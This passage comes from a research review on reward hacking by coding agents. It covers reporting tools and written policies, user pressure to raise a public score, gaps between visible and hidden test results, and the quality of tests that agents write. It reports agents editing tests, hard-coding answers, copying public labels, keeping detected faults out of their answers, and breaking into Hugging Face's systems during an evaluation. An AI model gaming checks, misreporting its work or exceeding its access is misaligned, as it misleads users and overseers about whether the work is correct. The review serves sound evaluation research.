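The experiment tested two measures, separately and together. The first was a tool for reporting a problem to a human reviewer. To use it, the agent had to name the type of problem, assess it, list what it had tried and recommend what the reviewer should do. The second was a written policy in the agent's workspace, which defined reward hacking as any approach that gets a passing score without a correct, general solution. The policy prohibited changing tests, returning memorised outputs, inventing results, interfering with the running program, copying leaked answers, skipping required checks and presenting a shortcut as legitimate work.

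With the policy alone, agents had to leave a task unfinished if completing it would break the policy. With both measures, they had to report the conflict. A fifth condition used neither measure. Instead, a few sentences in the prompt told the agent to avoid reward hacking.

Eight models attempted each problem five times, which gives 360 runs per condition. Gomez counted a run as hacking if the agent submitted a memorised answer or edited the test files, even if its solution was correct. The third column of this table leaves out the edits that accompanied a verified correct solution:

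| Condition | Hacking by act | Hacking without edits that came with a correct solution | Runs with a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither measure | 85 (23.6%) | 55 (15.3%) | no tool |
| Short instruction only | 61 (16.9%) | 28 (7.8%) | no tool |
| Reporting tool only | 54 (15.0%) | 38 (10.6%) | 59 (16.4%) |
| Policy only | 35 (9.7%) | 17 (4.7%) | no tool |
| Policy and reporting tool | 19 (5.3%) | 13 (3.6%) | 95 (26.4%) |

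With both measures in place, six of the eight models did not hack. Gemini 3.1 Pro's hacking rate fell from 55.6% to 24.4%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's fell from 24.4% to 17.8%. The share of problems solved correctly, which Gomez measured with independently written checkers, changed little, from 50.6% to 52.5%.

Combining the policy with the reporting tool reduces hacking by 78% on the first count and 76% on the second. The tool alone does slightly better than a short instruction on the first count, which counts acts, but worse on the second. Adding the tool to the policy results in 16 fewer hacking runs on the first count but only four fewer on the second. The second count still includes edits where the solution was wrong but did not pass, or where Gomez could not establish the outcome. Excluding those as well leaves 15 hacking runs for the policy alone and seven for the combination. It therefore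 remains unclear how much the tool adds to the policy.

Counting acts is still reasonable, even though an agent that corrects a faulty checker may have done something useful. Other people rely on that file, and agents mentioned the change in their submitted answer in only three of 95 cases across the four main conditions.

Agents often noticed that something was wrong but didn't mention it in their answers. Across all five conditions, they raised a concern about the tests in their visible reasoning or code comments in 44.3% of runs, but in the submitted answer in 11.8%. Agents disclosed more of these problems through the tool. GPT-4o compared the 154 reports with a list of known faults and judged that 153 named the actual defect. In the two conditions with the tool, agents identified the defect in their reasoning or comments in 38.2% of runs, or 48.3% when the reports are also counted.

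Agents hacked in only two of the runs in which they filed a report. Gomez concludes that the tool redirects agents from hacking to reporting, but the agents that reported may be the ones that were least likely to hack anyway. The prompt that introduced the tool also told agents that a report is "always preferable to gaming the tests", so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the advice to use it.

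The baseline rate is high partly because of how Gomez chose the models. Gomez first tested 14 models without either measure, then ran the full experiment on only the eight that hacked in at least 8% of runs. Claude Opus 4.8 (6.7%) and Claude Sonnet 5 (2.2%) fell below that threshold, and two other models never hacked. The rate across all 14 models was 15.1%. The selection runs also served as the baseline, so chance may account for some of the apparent improvement in models close to the threshold.

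Nine problems are also a small sample. After accounting for similarity between runs on the same problem, Gomez estimates that the odds of hacking were 5.6 times as high with neither measure as with both (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 14.6).

These results answer much of the objection about realism. Current models do hack when they meet accidental defects, but they almost never did so on nine comparison problems with sound checkers. Impossible tasks can also matter outside coding tests. Gomez points to an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in which agents met tasks that were impossible as configured, looked for workarounds without reporting the fault, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face is a platform for sharing AI models.

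But real defects are often harder to notice than planted ones. On the problem with the zero in its reference answer, the faulty test was hidden, and agents hacked in only 2.5% of baseline runs. On another problem, where a faulty case was visible, they hacked in 77.5%. ImpossibleBench is more like the second problem, so its rates are not a reliable estimate of how often agents cheat in everyday work.

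### Pressure to raise a visible score

A user who keeps asking for a better score may also push an agent towards shortcuts. *Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 34 tasks in which an agent builds a machine-learning model, for example to predict house prices or recognise dog breeds. Each task had a public evaluation set, whose correct answers the agent could read, and a private one that it never saw. These correspond to visible and hidden tests.

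After each of up to 30 rounds, a simulated user reported the public score and demanded a better one. Thirteen agents attempted every task three times, for a total of 1,326 runs. GPT-5.4 judged whether the agent had exploited the public answers, for instance by copying them into its predictions or training on them. Its verdicts matched those of human reviewers on 92.1% of a sample, and most of its errors were exploits it missed.

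The judge found exploitation in 403 runs (30%) and in all 34 tasks. The paper's conclusion gives 462 runs, but its rates for each model family are consistent with 403. GPT models exploited in 61.0% of runs and Claude models in 27.3%. GPT-5.4 did so in 97.1% of its runs and Llama 3.3 70B in none. Agents that did better on the private data also tended to exploit more, with a rank correlation of 0.77 after five rounds and 0.72 after 30.

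In runs with exploitation, the median round in which it first occurred was the 7th for GPT models and the 10th for Claude models, so an evaluation that stopped after one or two rounds would have missed most of it. GPT models usually copied the answers and reached a perfect public score, which ended the run. Claude models more often trained on the answers, which raised the score less directly, and they kept exploiting for an average of 4.87 rounds, compared with 1.83 for GPT models.

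The timing does not show that agents become less careful as a session goes on. A run counts as exploitative from the first round in which the agent takes a shortcut, so the number of exploitative runs can only rise. If an agent had the same 5% chance of taking a shortcut in every round, 23% of its runs would be exploitative after five rounds and 79% after 30.

Changing the tone of the user's messages gives better evidence, because the tasks stay the same. Chen, Lau and colleagues tried four levels of pressure with four strong agents on three tasks:

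| User's tone | Runs with exploitation by round 5 | Average first round of exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 25.0% | 19.67 |
| Firm | 58.3% | 8.17 |
| Insistent | 75.0% | 4.08 |
| Abusive | 41.7% | 12.17 |

Exploitation began more than 15 rounds earlier with insistent messages than with friendly ones, which suggests that the agents were responding to more than the length of the session. Abusive messages did not fit this pattern, and the reason is unclear from the experiment. Each level of pressure was tested in only 12 runs, so differences between neighbouring rows could be due to chance.

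The default instructions did not forbid using the public answers. They told the agent to focus on improving the benchmark score while respecting the task, and some engineers would think it reasonable to train on any labelled data they were given. Copying the answers is harder to defend, since it teaches the model nothing. The 30% rate therefore includes both clear cheating and behaviour that a user might have permitted.

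The same four agents exploited the answers in all 12 runs when the user was insistent and the prompt had no rule about the answers. When the prompt said to treat the answers as part of a held-out test, exploitation fell to nine of 12 runs. An explicit ban on using them for training, tuning or prediction reduced it to one. Under the ban, Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed copying the answers in one task, then reread the instruction and dropped the idea. Under the milder held-out test instruction, Claude Opus 4.6 decided that it should not train on the answers but then copied them into its submission, which scored a perfect 1.00 on the public data and 0.01 on the private data.

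## Comparing scores on visible and hidden tests

A program that passes 98% of the visible tests and 60% of the hidden ones has a visible-hidden gap of 38 percentage points. If the hidden tests fairly represent what the program has to do, anyone who relies on the visible score overrates the program by 38 points.

The gap between the visible and hidden pass rates is informative only alongside the rates themselves, because a bad program can also have a small gap. A program that fails every test has a gap of zero, but it is clearly worse than one that passes 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, which has a gap of 10 points.

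### Two ways to choose the hidden tests

Suppose the shop has ten tests of its fee function, and an evaluator hides three at random. A program that only stores the answers to the other seven would probably fail the hidden three, while one that calculates fees correctly would pass.

Now suppose the shop also offers discounts and, under its rules, the fee applies to the discounted price. The evaluator could leave the separate tests of fees and discounts visible and hide the tests that combine them. On a sale of 2,000 cents with a 10% discount, the customer pays 1,800 cents and the fee should be 90 cents. A program that calculates the fee before the discount charges 100. An agent could write such a program by honest mistake, and it would pass every separate test but fail the combined one.

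*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) withheld a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) instead hid tests that combine features the visible tests check separately. A random split makes the visible and hidden tests equally hard on average, so a program written without seeing either set would have the same expected score on both. Combined tests are usually harder than separate ones, so even that program would probably score higher on the visible tests in *SpecBench*.

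### Contest problems with a random split

EvilGenie consists of 154 hard programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench. Gabor and colleagues gave them to three commercial agents: Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each agent had ten minutes per problem and could edit the visible tests and the script that ran them. The researchers did not tell the agents about the hidden tests. They also checked for edits to the test files and had five language models judge the submitted code. A person reviewed whatever any of these methods flagged.

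Nine of the problems were ambiguous, with the kind of faulty checks that Gomez later studied. The other 145 were clear.

| Problems | Outcome | Codex | Claude Code | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 145 clear | Legitimate and correct | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| 145 clear | Hard-coded answers | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| 145 clear | Modified test file | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| 145 clear | Heuristic solution | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
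| 9 ambiguous | Legitimate and correct | 22.2% | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| 9 ambiguous | Hard-coded answers | 44.4% | 33.3% | 22.2% |
| 9 ambiguous | Heuristic solution | 11.1% | 22.2% | 0% |

A heuristic solution works on many inputs without solving the problem in general, for example by searching exhaustively when the input is small and returning zero when it is large. Gabor and colleagues count this as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking. The rates on ambiguous problems, 22% to 44%, are imprecise because there were only nine such problems, so each rate represents two to four programs per agent.

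Of the 462 submissions, 14 passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test. Seven of these were reward hacks, three were heuristic solutions, and four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. Another seven reward hacks did not show this pattern, because four passed every test and three failed some visible tests as well as hidden ones. On the clear problems alone, nine programs passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one, and only two of them were reward hacks.

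GPT-5 did better as a judge. On the clear problems, it wrongly flagged one legitimate program from Codex or Claude Code and missed no reward hack that the reviewers knew of. Gabor and colleagues conclude that the hidden tests added very little to a model judge. But the reviewers mainly checked submissions that some method had flagged and only spot-checked the rest, so a hack that both the methods and the spot checks missed would not count against the judge. Judging is also easier on short contest programs than in large repositories, where the monitors tested by Zhong and colleagues missed many passes obtained by cheating.

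These agents used models from 2025. Gabor and colleagues later ran models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in the same scaffold. They found no significant overall trend in the rate over time, although it fell among Anthropic's reasoning models. They caution that models may have learned to solve these tasks and now cheat on harder ones instead.

Among the even newer models in Gomez's baseline runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest hacking rate, at 55.6%. The rate was 37.8% for Grok 4.5, 13.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11.1% for Claude Fable 5. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7 Plus never hacked. The rate for Google's model is higher than in the EvilGenie table and the rate for OpenAI's is lower, but the scaffolds and time limits differ, and the older rates come from a single attempt at each problem.

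### Larger programs and combined features

The SpecBench tasks, published in May 2026, call for much larger programs. The paper gives the number of tasks as 30, though its appendix lists 31. They range from a parser for JSON, a common data format, to an operating-system kernel, and the reference programs range from about 1,500 to 110,000 lines. For each task, the agent received a written specification, placeholder code and the visible tests. Tasks have an average of 59 visible tests and 93 hidden ones, and the reference program passes both sets. In the database task, the visible tests check individual operations, such as joining two tables or grouping records, and the hidden tests use several of them in one query.

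Zhao and colleagues ran Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and an open-source agent called OpenCode with models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax. An outer program called the agent repeatedly and chose which version of the code to build on, using one of three search strategies:

- Linear refines a single program step by step and submits the last version.
- Autoresearch also refines one program but keeps the version with the best visible score.
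- AIDE builds a tree of versions, extends the most promising one, and can also begin new drafts.

The average visible score was close to perfect in most settings. Claude Code still had a gap of roughly 43 to 48 points between its visible and hidden scores under all three strategies. Codex had its best hidden scores with AIDE, but OpenCode had its largest gap with it, so no strategy was reliably better.

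Stronger and weaker models had similar visible scores, but stronger models scored higher on the hidden tests, so their gaps were smaller. Zhao and colleagues measured strength by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge that is only a rough guide to programming ability. In *Chasing the Public Score*, however, the better agents exploited the public answers more. The two results are compatible if most SpecBench gaps come from programs whose parts do not work together, because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes of that kind even if it is just as likely to take shortcuts.

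### Code size and search steps

The gap also widened as the reference program got larger. The SpecBench abstract gives an increase of 28 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. The body of the paper gives about 27 points and applies the figure to the 90th percentile, the gap that only one run in ten exceeds. The trend therefore describes bad cases rather than typical ones. At that rate, the 90th percentile would be about 50 points higher for the kernel than for the JSON parser. But code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R-squared = 0.21).

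The largest gap was 21 points among tasks with reference programs under 10,000 lines, and 100 points among those over 25,000 lines.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the number of connections between features grows faster than the number of features. As a simplified example, suppose that every feature passes its own tests and that any two features work together 90% of the time, independently of the other pairs. A test that combines three features depends on three pairs and passes 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the time. With five features, it depends on ten pairs and passes 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time. The visible score is 100% in both cases, so the gap between visible and hidden scores grows from 27 to 65 points without any gaming.

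Other differences between small and large tasks could contribute to the trend. The average reference program grows from 5,100 lines in the short tasks to 45,600 in the long ones, but the number of visible tests hardly changes (53 and 54). Visible tests therefore fall from about ten per thousand lines to just over one. The programming languages also differ, with seven of the nine short tasks using Python and all the long ones using C or Go. So the trend does not show that agents become more inclined to cheat on long tasks.

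In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, more search did not close the gap. The average gap across the middle half of runs stayed above zero throughout. Codex and Claude Code started with smaller gaps than OpenCode, but their gaps grew in later steps. The 90th percentile of the gap often grew as well. The average gap changed less with Autoresearch than with the other strategies.

Some of this growth is expected. A program that barely works fails both sets of tests, so its gap can't be large until its visible score rises. Each new candidate is also another chance for a wrong program to pass the visible tests, and the selection calculation showed that more attempts don't make a passing program more trustworthy.

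An earlier study by the same group, included as an appendix to SpecBench, has firmer numbers on the effect of more search steps. Three models tried to speed up GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. The agent saw how fast its kernel ran in isolation, while the hidden measure was how fast a whole model trained with it. The visible measure improved but the hidden one didn't on 26.4% of tasks after 10 steps and on 57.8% after 100.

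The group called all such cases reward hacking, but honest work can produce them too. Doubling the speed of a kernel that takes up 1% of training time makes training about 0.5% faster, which measurement noise could easily hide.

The group also had models review their own work for signs of reward hacking whenever the visible score improved. This did not reliably reduce reward hacking. The rate fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on GPU kernels but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on algorithm-design problems.

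### Showing the agent harder tests

If agents build disconnected features because the visible tests require nothing more, showing them tests that combine features should help. Zhao and colleagues added such tests to the visible suite in two stages and left the hidden suite unchanged. The tests added in the second stage were about as hard as the hidden ones.

On the database task, the gap between visible and hidden test scores fell from 35 points to 9 when the researchers added combined tests. That task has only 11 hidden tests, so 9 points is about one test. On the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, which they attribute to conflicting demands on closely connected code. On several other tasks the gap barely changed, perhaps because the agents couldn't make the features work together even when they could see the tests.

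Adding hard tests to the visible suite can lower the visible score, which shrinks the gap between the visible and hidden scores even if the program is no better. The change in the hidden score is a better measure of whether the extra tests improved the software.

### Why the two studies disagree about hidden tests

Gabor and colleagues concluded that hidden tests contributed little, while Zhao and colleagues built their benchmark around them. The tasks explain part of this difference. A contest program usually does one thing, so tests withheld at random resemble the visible ones. Of the 276 submissions that passed every visible test on EvilGenie's clear problems, only nine failed a hidden one. A database has many parts that must share information, and SpecBench's hidden tests target the places where that sharing is most likely to fail.

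The studies also use hidden tests for different purposes. Gabor and colleagues used them to identify cheating and compared the results with human judgements of the code, which revealed false alarms and missed cases. Zhao and colleagues defined reward hacking as a difference between the visible and hidden test scores, so by that definition the hidden tests could not produce a false alarm.

A judge and a hidden test are also good at finding different faults. A model reading a short contest program can easily spot a list of stored answers. In a database with 30,000 lines of code, it might overlook that grouping does not work on joined tables, but a hidden test would reveal the fault with a single query that uses both.

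### Whether a gap proves reward hacking

Zhao and colleagues argue that any positive gap reflects gaming, because the hidden tests add no requirements to the specification. If they are right about the requirements, a program that fails a hidden test does not fully meet the specification. But the agent may have tried to meet the whole specification and failed, without gaming the visible tests.

The paper's case studies include both possibilities. On the C compiler task, Codex produced a 2,900-line table that matched the visible test programs to stored outputs. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. AIDE chose the table because it had the higher visible score, so the result was partly due to the search strategy.

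On the database task, agents often wrote a separate piece of code for each operation. One such program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because it could not group by columns from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this was not deliberate. When they sorted the programs by type of failure, deliberate exploits were rare, and disconnected features and missed edge cases were much more common. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), another benchmark of very long tasks, no submitted exploit earned a reward.

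The clearest counterexample to the claim about gaming is a 186,000-line compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision, using a separate collection of more than 900 C programs as tests. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of its hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Gaming can't explain this gap, because the visible tests played no part in the compiler's development.

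Almost all of that gap came from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected, such as one that defines the same variable twice. The tests used in development checked only that valid programs ran correctly. Zhao and colleagues present the case as evidence that human-guided work also leads to reward hacking, but they trace the gap to the structure of the test suite, and an ordinary oversight is enough to explain it. The case also weakens their claim that the hidden tests only combine features from the visible ones, because 61 of the 299 hidden tests for the compiler task check whether the compiler rejects invalid code, which is a separate requirement from running valid code correctly.

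Scores on visible and hidden tests can also differ because the visible tests are wrong. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model revised code that had failed automatically generated tests. The revised code passed those tests on 22 of 220 tasks, but 14 of these 22 programs failed the hidden tests. Some may have failed because they followed a mistaken test. When the model could see only whether its code had passed, and not the generated tests themselves, fewer programs passed the generated tests, but slightly fewer passed the hidden ones too.

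*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes undeserved passes caused by a weak grader from those an agent gets by exploiting the grader. In one case, an agent passed even though it put the seven tests it had to write in a new file instead of the existing file that the grading criteria required. The paper attributes this pass to a weak grader because it found no evidence that the agent had exploited the grader.

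A gap between visible and hidden test scores proves cheating when no honest program could produce it. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built such a task in *Countdown-Code*, where a model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model can pass the supplied test with a wrong answer only by changing the test or the problem.

Bugs and incomplete solutions can also produce a gap between visible and hidden test scores, so Khalifa and colleagues stopped treating a gap as proof of cheating when they moved to ordinary programming problems. They had GPT-5-nano look for copied test values and other code written only to pass the visible tests. It found such code in 4% of the Qwen2.5-Coder-7B programs that passed the visible tests. After the model had trained on Countdown-Code, including examples of cheating, the share was 41%.

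## Measurements of the tests agents write

A project without a hidden test suite depends on the tests in its repository, and agents now write many of them. Researchers can assess these tests by asking an agent for a test suite and counting how many known faults it detects, or by examining the test files that agents have added to public projects.

### Writing tests from a specification

In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents a written specification but no code and asked them to write a complete test suite. The 165 tasks are based on open-source command-line programs in Rust, Go, C or C++. The median program has about 7,000 lines, and the median specification about 5,600 words.

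To make the specifications detailed enough for a careful tester to work from, the researchers had Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, describe every behaviour that a program's existing reference tests check. Other agents then wrote programs and tests from this draft, and the researchers traced each failure to either the agent or the specification. They corrected the specification and repeated the process until the specification accounted for fewer than 5% of the failures among the generated tests.

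Agents also planted the faults. Each fault breaks one requirement and is meant to make one reference test fail. The researchers discarded faults that the intended test missed or that more than 20% of the other tests caught. This left an average of 74 faults per program, 73% of which are detected by exactly one reference test. In the shop's program, such a fault might charge the wrong fee only when a sale has two discounts. A suite with no two-discount sale would miss it, however many other sales it covers.

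The validity rate is the share of an agent's tests that pass on the reference program. Only valid tests count towards the mutation score (the share of planted faults detected), because a test that fails on every program would otherwise appear to detect every fault. The reference suite detects all the faults, so a score of 100% is possible. The researchers also asked the same agents to write programs from the specifications and ran the reference tests on those programs.

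| Model | Mutation score | Valid tests | Reference tests passed by its own programs | Cost per test suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% | $10.56 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% | $2.18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% | $1.63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% | $0.89 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% | $0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% | $0.03 |

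Egashira and colleagues conclude that agents can build software they cannot verify. The comparison between building and testing is somewhat uneven, because one general line of code can satisfy dozens of tests, while a tester has to think of each case separately. The researchers also removed the faults that many tests would catch, so the scores measure how well a suite finds narrow faults. Agents would probably catch a larger share of obvious bugs.

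Agents may have scored low because the specification was unclear and they left out tests whose correct results they were unsure of. To check this, the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol a compiled copy of the reference program, which it could run on any input to see the correct output. Its validity rate rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but its mutation score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. The suites mostly lacked the inputs that would expose the faults, and access to correct outputs did little to help the agent find them.

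On 30 programs with extensive official documentation, Sol's mutation score was 25.5% with the researchers' specification and 4.0% with the documentation, which is vaguer. Most real projects have something closer to the documentation, so the scores in the table may be higher than agents would get on those projects.

Sol wrote about 80% fewer tests than the reference suites contain. Raising its reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest one tested increased its score from 31.3% to 46.5%, so some of the weakness comes from how much reasoning the model does. But Claude Opus 5 wrote only 9% fewer tests than the reference suites and still missed 44.5% of the faults.

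One fault in ast-grep, a tool for searching code, made the program ignore the second file when a search covered several, which the specification allows. Opus tested a search of two files and caught the fault, while Sol tested only single files and missed it. Another fault made the program produce a script for completing commands in the wrong kind of terminal. Opus checked only that the script was long and included the program's commands. Like the shop's `test_close`, this test used the right input but accepted a wrong result.

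Combining suites from different models helped little. Opus's suites alone detected 54% of the faults, and adding the suites from Sol and Gemini raised this to 59%. None of the three models' suites detected the remaining 41%. Iyengar similarly found many wrong answers that most of a panel of models accepted as correct.

### Writing tests for existing code

Agents scored higher in a study where they could read the code. Pasternak and colleagues removed the human tests from 240 projects of up to 10,000 lines, divided equally among Python, C++ and Rust, and had three agents write new suites. The suites written by Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 had an average mutation score of 81.8%, compared with 77.6% for Cursor with Grok 4.6, 72.4% for Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol and 62.5% for the human suites.

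The planted faults were simple automatic edits, such as swapping a plus for a minus, which many tests can detect. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement over TestSuiteBench came from seeing the code and how much from the faults being easier to detect.

Each human-written test covered an average of 8.5 lines of the program, compared with 11.6 for Codex, 3.7 for Cursor and 2.2 for Claude Code. Claude Code typically wrote more than seven times as many tests as the humans had. The average numbers of tests are much closer, at 299 and 263, probably because a few human suites are very large. Small tests make it easier to find the cause of a failure, but they took more tokens here, with Claude Code using 7.3 times as many input tokens as Codex for each fault it detected.

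Some of the tests were vacuous, meaning that they still passed after the researchers replaced the program's functions with placeholders:

| Author of the tests | Python | C++ | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 10.1% | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Cursor | 7.4% | 14.8% | 14.5% |
| Codex | 3.9% | 7.8% | 11.4% |
| Humans | 7.9% | 10.1% | 13.2% |

Although the three agents were told not to write tests that assert nothing, they wrote vacuous tests at an average rate within half a percentage point of the human rate. The study therefore gives no evidence that agents write more vacuous tests than people do.

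The differences between languages may partly come from the placeholders. In Python they returned the empty value `None`, but in C++ and Rust some returned a default such as zero. A sensible test that checks that a sale of 0 cents has a fee of 0 would pass on a placeholder that always returns zero, so it would count as vacuous.

Mutation scores fell as projects got larger:

| Author of the tests | Under 1,000 lines | 1,000 to 5,000 lines | 5,000 to 10,000 lines |
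|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 86.3% | 81.7% | 75.2% |
| Cursor | 85.2% | 78.6% | 64.7% |
| Codex | 83.7% | 73.1% | 54.6% |
| Humans | 67.4% | 61.6% | 56.6% |

Quality fell by 29 points for Codex and 21 for Cursor, compared with about 11 for both Claude Code and humans. Pasternak and colleagues say that quality falls faster for agents than for humans, which is true of Codex and Cursor but not of Claude Code.

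Codex wrote few additional tests for large projects, which may explain why its tests covered less of the code. It wrote an average of 32 tests for a small project and 58 for a large one, while Claude Code wrote 152 and 503. The share of lines that Codex's tests executed fell from 93.5% to 75.5%, although the share of its tests that were vacuous stayed at about 8%. Codex spent less than three minutes on an average large project even though its token budget was unlimited. This looks more like stopping early than a limit on ability, although larger programs may also be harder to test.

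In a follow-up on 41 projects, the researchers told Codex to list every source file, work out expected results independently of the program's output, and measure coverage before it stopped. Line coverage rose from 92.2% to 96.4% and the mutation score from 70.0% to 73.6%. The researchers compared one run under the new instructions with the average of three under the old ones, so chance may explain some of these modest gains.

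The same agents were less dependable at translating tests. Pasternak and colleagues converted 50 C++ projects to Rust and asked the agents to convert the human-written tests too. The average mutation score fell only slightly, from 55.9% for the originals to between 48.9% and 51.4% for the translations. On individual projects, however, the translated suite detected fewer faults than the original in 55% of cases, and in the worst case its score fell by nearly 70% relative to the original.

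Suites that the agents wrote from the Rust code alone nearly always did better than suites translated from C++. They are not a substitute, however, because the original C++ tests record what the old program was supposed to do, and an agent that sees only the Rust code may write tests that confirm mistakes in the conversion.

### Feedback that strengthens a suite

A test suite can improve if the agent writing it learns which faults the suite misses. In *Test vs Mutant*, Chang, Fang and colleagues (2026) had one agent write tests while another tried to plant faults that the tests would miss. The first agent received a description of every missed fault, such as `x + y` changed to `x - y`. It then had to write a test that passed on the original program and failed on the altered one. The second agent responded with new faults on lines that no test had executed and on lines where earlier faults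 had gone undetected.

The experiment used Defects4J, a collection of past bugs in Java projects, and GPT-OSS-120B, an older open model. A suite detected a bug if at least one test failed on the buggy version but not on the fixed one. Over nine alternating turns, the detection rate rose from 35.3% to 67.6%, while line coverage rose only from 88.0% to 94.8%.

A second experiment, on 50 of the bugs, compared different kinds of feedback:

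| Feedback to the test-writing agent | Bugs detected | Line coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None, first suite only | 26% | 68.6% |
| Lines that no test executed | 34% | 80.3% |
| Notice that some faults survived, without details | 40% | 77.5% |
| Descriptions of surviving faults from a rule-based tool | 46% | 85.7% |
| Descriptions of surviving faults from the second agent | 54% | 88.2% |

Describing the surviving faults helped much more than listing the unexecuted lines. A list of lines can prompt the agent to run more code, but it does not identify tests that run the right code but check the result too loosely. The smaller differences are uncertain, since the gap between 34% and 40% is only three bugs. The first suites also detected 35.3% of the bugs in one experiment and 26% in the other, although according to the paper both experiments use the same bugs.

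Both agents worked from the fixed version of each program, so they could treat its behaviour as correct. An agent testing its own new code can't assume that. Suppose the shop's program still rounds down, and a planted fault changes the fee on a sale of 1,999 cents from 99 to 20. A test that expects 99 would pass on the original and detect the fault, but it would also fail once the rounding bug was fixed.

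Starting from the fixed version can also give the agents a hint. In the paper's main example, two planted faults undid part of the human repair and so recreated the original bug. Chang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but say that, for most bugs, no planted fault is on a line the repair introduced.

*TDD-Agent* (Yu, Li et al., 2026) studied an agent that had no correct program to work from. The agent wrote tests for a missing Python function, then wrote the function. If a test failed, it was prompted to work out why and could change either the code or the tests. If every test passed, it was advised in a prompt to strengthen them. It could continue for up to ten rounds or stop when it was satisfied.

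Yu and colleagues ran the tests from each round on the correct function and on versions with planted faults. The share of suites that passed on the correct function, their line coverage and their mutation scores generally rose over the rounds. Some of the rise in mutation score comes from the scoring rule, which gives zero to any suite that fails on the correct function. Correcting one wrong expectation could therefore raise a suite's score sharply without adding any checks.

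The code improved too. The full method solved 78.2% of 455 tasks with GPT-5-mini, 90.8% with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 59.3% with Qwen3-Coder-30B. The reduced versions, including one that could change the code but not the tests, solved at most 72.1%, 81.5% and 57.4% with the same models.

In most of the remaining failures, the function passed the agent's own tests and failed the project's hidden ones. The agent can learn from a failing test that its code and tests disagree, but when both contain the same misreading, the tests pass. In less than 10% of failures, the agent changed correct code to suit a wrong test or dropped a valid test to suit wrong code. In later rounds, Qwen also sometimes stopped while its own tests were still failing.

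### Assertions, flaky tests and mocks in public projects

Controlled studies show what agents can do when asked for tests. *Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) examines the tests they add to ordinary projects, comparing 179,732 Python test files from agents' pull requests with 24,941 from humans' pull requests. A program read the files without running them and classed an assertion as strong if it checked something specific, such as an exact value or a particular error.

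By this measure, 88.1% of the recognised assertions in human files were strong, compared with 85.4% in an equally large random sample of the agents' files. But the program recognised assertions in only 6.9% of the human files and 16.3% of all the agents' files. It could not properly parse the plain `assert` statements used with pytest, a popular Python testing tool, which probably explains much of why these percentages are so low. Even the shop's `assert fee(1999) == 100` would not have counted as strong. The paper says this flaw invalidates a direct comparison, although its abstract reports one.

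Agents used unusual inputs more often than humans did. The program found a zero passed directly to a function in 27.7% of the sampled agent files and 11.2% of the human ones. It would have missed a zero that was first stored in a variable, so a difference in coding style could account for some of the gap.

Jhanglani and colleagues also looked for signs of flaky tests, which pass on some runs and fail on others even though the code has not changed. They counted features such as random numbers, the system clock and file access, and found an average of 0.41 per file for agents and 0.30 for humans. These are only warning signs, since a test that opens a file may be stable. The paper describes a plan to run each flagged test 100 times but reports no results, so the share of tests that were actually flaky is unknown.

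Another concern is the use of mocks, which stand in for real components. If the shop's program gets exchange rates from a website, a test can replace the website with a mock that always returns the same rate. The test is then fast and repeatable, but it will still pass if the website changes its format and the program stops working.

Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, examined 1.2 million commits made in 2025 to Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects. Commits by agents changed test files 23% of the time, compared with 13% for other commits. Among the commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the rest.

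They identified mocks by looking for names containing words such as "mock", "stub" or "fake", which was correct in 94 of 100 commits checked by hand. A commit counted if it added even one such name, so agents' higher rate may be partly due to their commits containing more test code. Agents may also work more often on programs that depend on outside services. The higher rate is consistent with overuse, but proving overuse would require finding tests in which the real component would have worked just as well.

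### Tests for the lines agents change

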